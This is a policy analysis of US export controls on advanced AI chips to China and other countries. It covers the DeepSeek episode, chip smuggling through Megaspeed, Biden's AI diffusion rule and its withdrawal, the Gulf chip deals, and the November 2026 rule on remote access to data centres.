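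Much of this growth came from closing loopholes in the original controls. BIS dropped the link-speed test because Nvidia had designed a chip around it, and covered foreign subsidiaries because Chinese companies could otherwise buy through them. But even a fixed limit covers more chips every year, because ordinary chips improve. By October 2023 a few high-end gaming chips were powerful enough for BIS to require notice before their export, although Sullivan gives gaming as an example of what the controls leave out. Keeping the controls narrow requires a rule for removing items, and the Biden administration never published one. Trump's H200 decision did remove a chip, but one with more than three times the permitted TPP.

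### DeepSeek and the six-month lead

The best-known evidence against the controls came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned through problems nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model R1 was built on, says that the company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and estimates that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments.

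Critics concluded that scarcity had taught Chinese engineers to do more with less. Sullivan told The Verge that the Chinese government had helped to hype the release to persuade the West that controls were futile, and that DeepSeek's own chief executive had repeatedly named chips as the company's main constraint. The chief executive's statements are good evidence because they contradict the message that Beijing wanted to send. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which the 2022 rule allowed, so the episode is poor evidence of what a Chinese company could do under the stricter 2023 rule. Both sides can still cite it, since DeepSeek's engineers got remarkable results from limited hardware but used more than two thousand very powerful American chips.

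By October 2026 Sullivan put the American lead in the most advanced models at about six months. The Harvard Crimson reported that he credited it largely to access to advanced chips, while Ylli Bajraktari, who runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, called the race increasingly "neck and neck". David Sacks, who opposes much of Sullivan's policy, had estimated six to nine months in June. Since the two men disagree on policy but give similar estimates, the figure is probably about right. It doesn't settle their argument, because nobody can observe what would have happened if China had bought as many H100s as it wanted. Six months is a small lead after four years of controls if the aim was the largest possible one, but without the controls there might be no lead at all.

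Sullivan now judges the controls by a different standard. He told The Wire China that they were working "for the intended purpose" of giving the United States a huge advantage in computing power, and that how this would turn into a long-term advantage in AI remained to be seen. The first claim is well supported. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. But in 2022 the advantage in computing power was meant to produce a lead in AI. The six-month figure suggests that much of that advantage does not carry over into AI, partly because Chinese developers can train their models to imitate American ones.

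### Smuggling and the Huang hearing

The United States also loses some of its advantage in chips. Sullivan said at Harvard that China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%, according to The Harvard Crimson. If he is right, roughly nine-tenths of the computing power available to China comes through gaps in the controls. That would be a severe criticism of enforcement under his own administration as well as Trump's, and it would mean that the controls could do far more if properly enforced.

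Sullivan's 40% is probably too high as a measure of the overall balance of computing power. Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, estimates that the United States has six or seven times as much computing power installed as Chinese firms have available, which puts China at about 15% of the US level. The two figures measure different things, since Sullivan compared China with Nvidia alone, and Google and Amazon also design AI chips. Still, the gap between them shows how uncertain any estimate of smuggled and rented computing power is.

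The case of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, shows how the leak can work. Chris McGuire (2026) retraces it in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing on New York Times reporting. In October 2023 BIS barred unlicensed sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, a newly registered Singaporean firm took over Megaspeed, making Megaspeed Singaporean on paper. Four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without needing a licence.

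Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible supplier was Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. The rules did not forbid sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

Huang testified about this to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said he had probably learned around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China illegally, but had not known that Megaspeed was diverting any. Senators asked him several times how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire found his answers evasive. Huang also said he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold chips to. Investigators have not yet determined whether Nvidia knew that Megaspeed was a Chinese shell company or was diverting chips.

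The number of chips matters most for judging the policy, and it is still unknown. The rest of the evidence from Megaspeed can support either side. A shell company could get round the control within a month, so it was badly enforced, and perhaps no government can enforce a control on goods this small and valuable. But buyers went to great trouble and expense to get these chips, which they would hardly have done if Huawei's were good enough. This counts against Huang's argument in particular, because it depends on Chinese substitutes being close.

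### Two policies compared

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published the day before the hearing, estimates what different policies would do by 2030. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds compare a transactional policy, in which Chinese firms rent computing power through large American cloud companies, with strict enforcement that stops smuggling, limits renting and cancels the H200 licences. Under strict enforcement, the American advantage in computing power would grow from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. Under the transactional policy, it would peak at 7 times that year. After that, the size of the advantage depends heavily on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

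| American advantage in computing power, 2030 | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the larger advantage in both columns, which supports Sullivan. Huang objects that policy helps determine which column applies, because strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly and sales of American chips keep it slow. If he is entirely right, the choice is between the top left and bottom right of the table, and the advantage is 5 times in both. Strict controls would then cost the United States revenue without increasing its advantage, and it would face a stronger Chinese chip industry after 2030. If policy has only a modest effect on Chinese production, strict enforcement is clearly better.

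The effect may be modest. According to Rhodium Group, the Chinese government tries to do without American chips even when Washington offers them, because it wants to be self-reliant. Selling it more chips is therefore unlikely to make it dependent on them. Even so, the table measures only computing power. The six-month lead in October 2026 came with roughly 6 times as much computing power, and nobody knows how many more months 12 or 17 times as much would add.

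Goujon and Reynolds think the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep changing. Congress may narrow the choice. McGuire expects it to pass three measures before the end of 2026, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would bar ASML from selling China any of its immersion lithography machines, the less advanced kind that China can still buy. It would affect the result in 2030 more directly than the AI Overwatch Act because it targets the growth of Chinese production. It would also need Dutch cooperation, or enough American pressure to do without it.

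## Who else should be allowed to buy the chips?

How well the controls on China work depends on what other buyers do with their chips. A company in Malaysia can buy a server and ship it to China, or keep it in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese company over the internet. Sales to other countries also affect where the largest AI systems are trained, and under whose laws. The Biden administration tried to address both problems with the AI diffusion rule, which it issued on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office.

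### How the rule divided the world

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but exempted sales the bureau considered safe. How the rule treated a buyer depended on both its location and its parent company's headquarters, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany did not count as German.

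Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy the chips without a licence for use in those countries once they had certified that they would meet certain conditions. The existing restrictions stayed in place for China, Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo. The remaining countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, formed a middle group. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 of them.

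BIS would normally approve licences for a middle-group country until its installed chips reached a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, and refuse them after that. The cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap in H100s was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the same figure and adds that a government could double its cap by giving Washington security assurances. Elon Musk's company xAI already had about 100,000 H100s in one data centre in Memphis.

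The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) exempted small orders from licensing, letting each buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. A parent company and its subsidiaries shared one allowance, so a firm could not increase its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, points out that these orders also did not count towards the national cap.

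Larger buyers could apply to become approved data-centre operators, which meant meeting American standards for cybersecurity, staff and supply chains. A company based in a middle-group country could get "national" approval, with its own allowance in each country where it built data centres. BIS set these allowances about a year behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need.

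| Limit under the diffusion rule | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Middle-group country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country with security assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National operator in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

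The national cap was much looser than it looked because chips sent to approved operators did not count against it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. By 2027, a single approved company could have had more than six times as many chips in a country as all the unapproved buyers there combined. The cap mainly pressured companies to seek approval and accept the security conditions that came with it.

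Companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply for "universal" approval, a single authorisation to build in most of the world. Approved companies could put no more than 25% of their computing power outside the United States and its 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, an American cloud company with a million H100s would have needed to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and could have placed at most 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

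The last part of the rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS would normally refuse licences for exports outside the allied countries, although companies based in allied countries could store weights elsewhere under strict security. BIS reasoned that a thief could copy stolen weights endlessly and remove the model's safeguards. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet.

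The control exempted open models and any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there is no need to steal a model when a better one is free to download. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt. With the best open models only some months behind the frontier, the control would have covered little beyond the newest American systems.

### The case against the rule

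Foreign Affairs does not mention the diffusion rule in its description of Sullivan's April 2026 interview. On the day the rule came out, Sullivan defended it to reporters, saying it would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States or close allies. He did not want that capacity to move offshore as chip and battery production had, since Washington was now spending heavily to bring those industries back. His 2026 essay repeatedly raises the same worry about lost production, which has little to do with smuggling.

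In the same month, according to The Verge, Sullivan told Bloomberg that technology chief executives "by and large" accepted the need for export controls, and that he was not worried about Trump making deals with them to loosen the restrictions. But Nvidia and Oracle were already publicly attacking the new rule. Nvidia said the rule would squander America's technological lead, and Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, warned that it would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors.

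China could not have supplied that market in 2025, because Huawei was not making enough AI chips even for Chinese customers. The caps for 120 countries add up to 6 million H100s, so most countries would never have reached theirs. Only the few countries planning very large data centres had a reason to look elsewhere, and their companies could have sought approval. The objection is stronger over a longer period, because a government choosing whose chips and software to build on for the next decade has to consider whether Washington might cut off the supply. The rule gave 120 governments a new reason to consider that risk.

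Several allies objected to being in the middle group. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on the allied list, and the European Commission complained as soon as the rule came out. A German company could have bought chips freely for a data centre in Munich, but one in Warsaw would have counted towards its limits on building abroad. BIS said that it chose the allied countries because they had measures against diversion and economies likely to use AI in the common interest, but did not explain why Poland or Portugal failed to meet these criteria.

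The identical caps were also hard to defend. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* noted that India and the Solomon Islands would get the same allocation, and predicted a compliance nightmare. Supporters of the rule can answer that approved operators offered a way past the cap, and that BIS planned to review the allocations every year. That answers the practical complaint better than the diplomatic one, because Poland would still have needed American approval for something Spain could do without it.

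The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. The agency told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

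The complaint about burden was fair, since even a routine sale to an ally would have needed new paperwork. The claim about innovation can't be checked because BIS never enforced the rule. The diplomatic complaint was the best of the three, but BIS could have met it by moving more countries onto the allied list or raising their caps. Withdrawing the whole rule also removed the conditions on renting out computing power, and the replacement took 18 months.

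### The Gulf deals

Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the withdrawal, and Nvidia announced that it would sell several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, a new Saudi state-backed AI company. Two days later in Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE announced plans for an AI campus that would use five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, of which a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there.

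Even if each of those chips were only as powerful as an H100, one year's imports would be ten times the UAE's three-year cap. The limits on American operators would have been the larger obstacle, because most of the chips were for them. To keep 400,000 chips in the UAE under 7% of their total, they would have needed about 5.7 million chips.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised fewer chips than the agreements provided for. It allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 could have bought that many as an approved operator under Biden's rule.

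The UAE campus is a mistake by the standard Sullivan set in January 2025, because it would put some of the world's largest AI infrastructure outside both the United States and its close allies. He and Feldman later warned about companies building abroad for cheaper energy and looser rules, and that warning also fits the Gulf closely. But he can't consistently object to all chip sales there, because in 2024 the Biden administration supported Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The disagreement is about how much computing power to put in the UAE.

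Supporters of the Gulf deals reply that the region has money and energy that American developers need, and that American companies would run most of the chips. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about theft and diversion, which depend more on who runs the chips than on where they are. It is a weaker answer to concerns about control in a crisis, because the host government can put pressure on a data centre's owner, and the UAE is just across the water from Iran, with which the United States was at war in the spring of 2026.

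In July 2025 Trump made the approach behind the Gulf deals general policy, with an executive order creating a programme to export complete American AI systems, from chips and data centres to models and applications, with government help on financing. Sullivan also wants American AI to be widely adopted, but Biden's rule used access to chips as a reward for accepting security conditions, while the export programme is built on the idea that adoption itself is the main source of American influence. The Gulf licences combine the two approaches by including security requirements, but a government eager to sell has less leverage when a buyer resists such requirements.

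### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could use American chips without owning them. The controls applied when a chip was shipped or changed hands, so a Chinese developer could rent chips in Malaysia without a new export. In its January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS still expected to deny sales to Chinese-owned buyers outside China, but those companies could rent from another owner.

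The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap on 16 November 2026, when it filed the rule that finally replaced Biden's. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had by then stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. BIS (2026) states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

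The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that the seller knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later. Data centres that already served them have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, or may lose access to future exports. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

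Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, counted across linked data centres. DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly three times as many chips of similar power, so a Chinese company would need a licence to rent a cluster that large from one operator.

Biden's rule also limited renting. Allied buyers had to certify that they would not rent any company from outside the allied group enough computing power to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. At 16-bit precision, 760 H100s running at full theoretical speed would need more than four years to perform that many operations. The Trump administration's rule is therefore considerably stricter on Chinese customers than Biden's rule, which the administration withdrew. Trump's rule is also much narrower, because a Polish or Indian company can rent as much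 as it likes.

The November rule revives one of the earlier rule's aims, keeping China from getting computing power through other countries. It drops the other, keeping most frontier training in the United States and its allies, along with the national caps, the limits on where American companies can build and the control on model weights. BIS instead added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies building there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. BIS also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, even though it had complained in 2025 that Biden's rule insulted American partners.

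The new method depends on knowing who the customer is, whereas a quota limits the damage even when the customer lies. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips to China, spent billions of dollars. Under a quota, it would probably have hit the cap on unapproved buyers for the whole of Singapore, because 50,000 H100s, the most the cap allowed, cost $1.5 billion at roughly $30,000 each. Under the November rule it would still need a licence, so officials would at least have a chance to ask who owned it. A similar shell company in a country without a licence requirement would only have to deceive its supplier.

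BIS will review applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, so the rule could allow a steady licensed trade or almost none. Chinese companies could also spread their demand over many unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold in each. This would work much better for running a finished model, since separate data centres can answer separate users, than for training a large one, which requires the chips to exchange results constantly.
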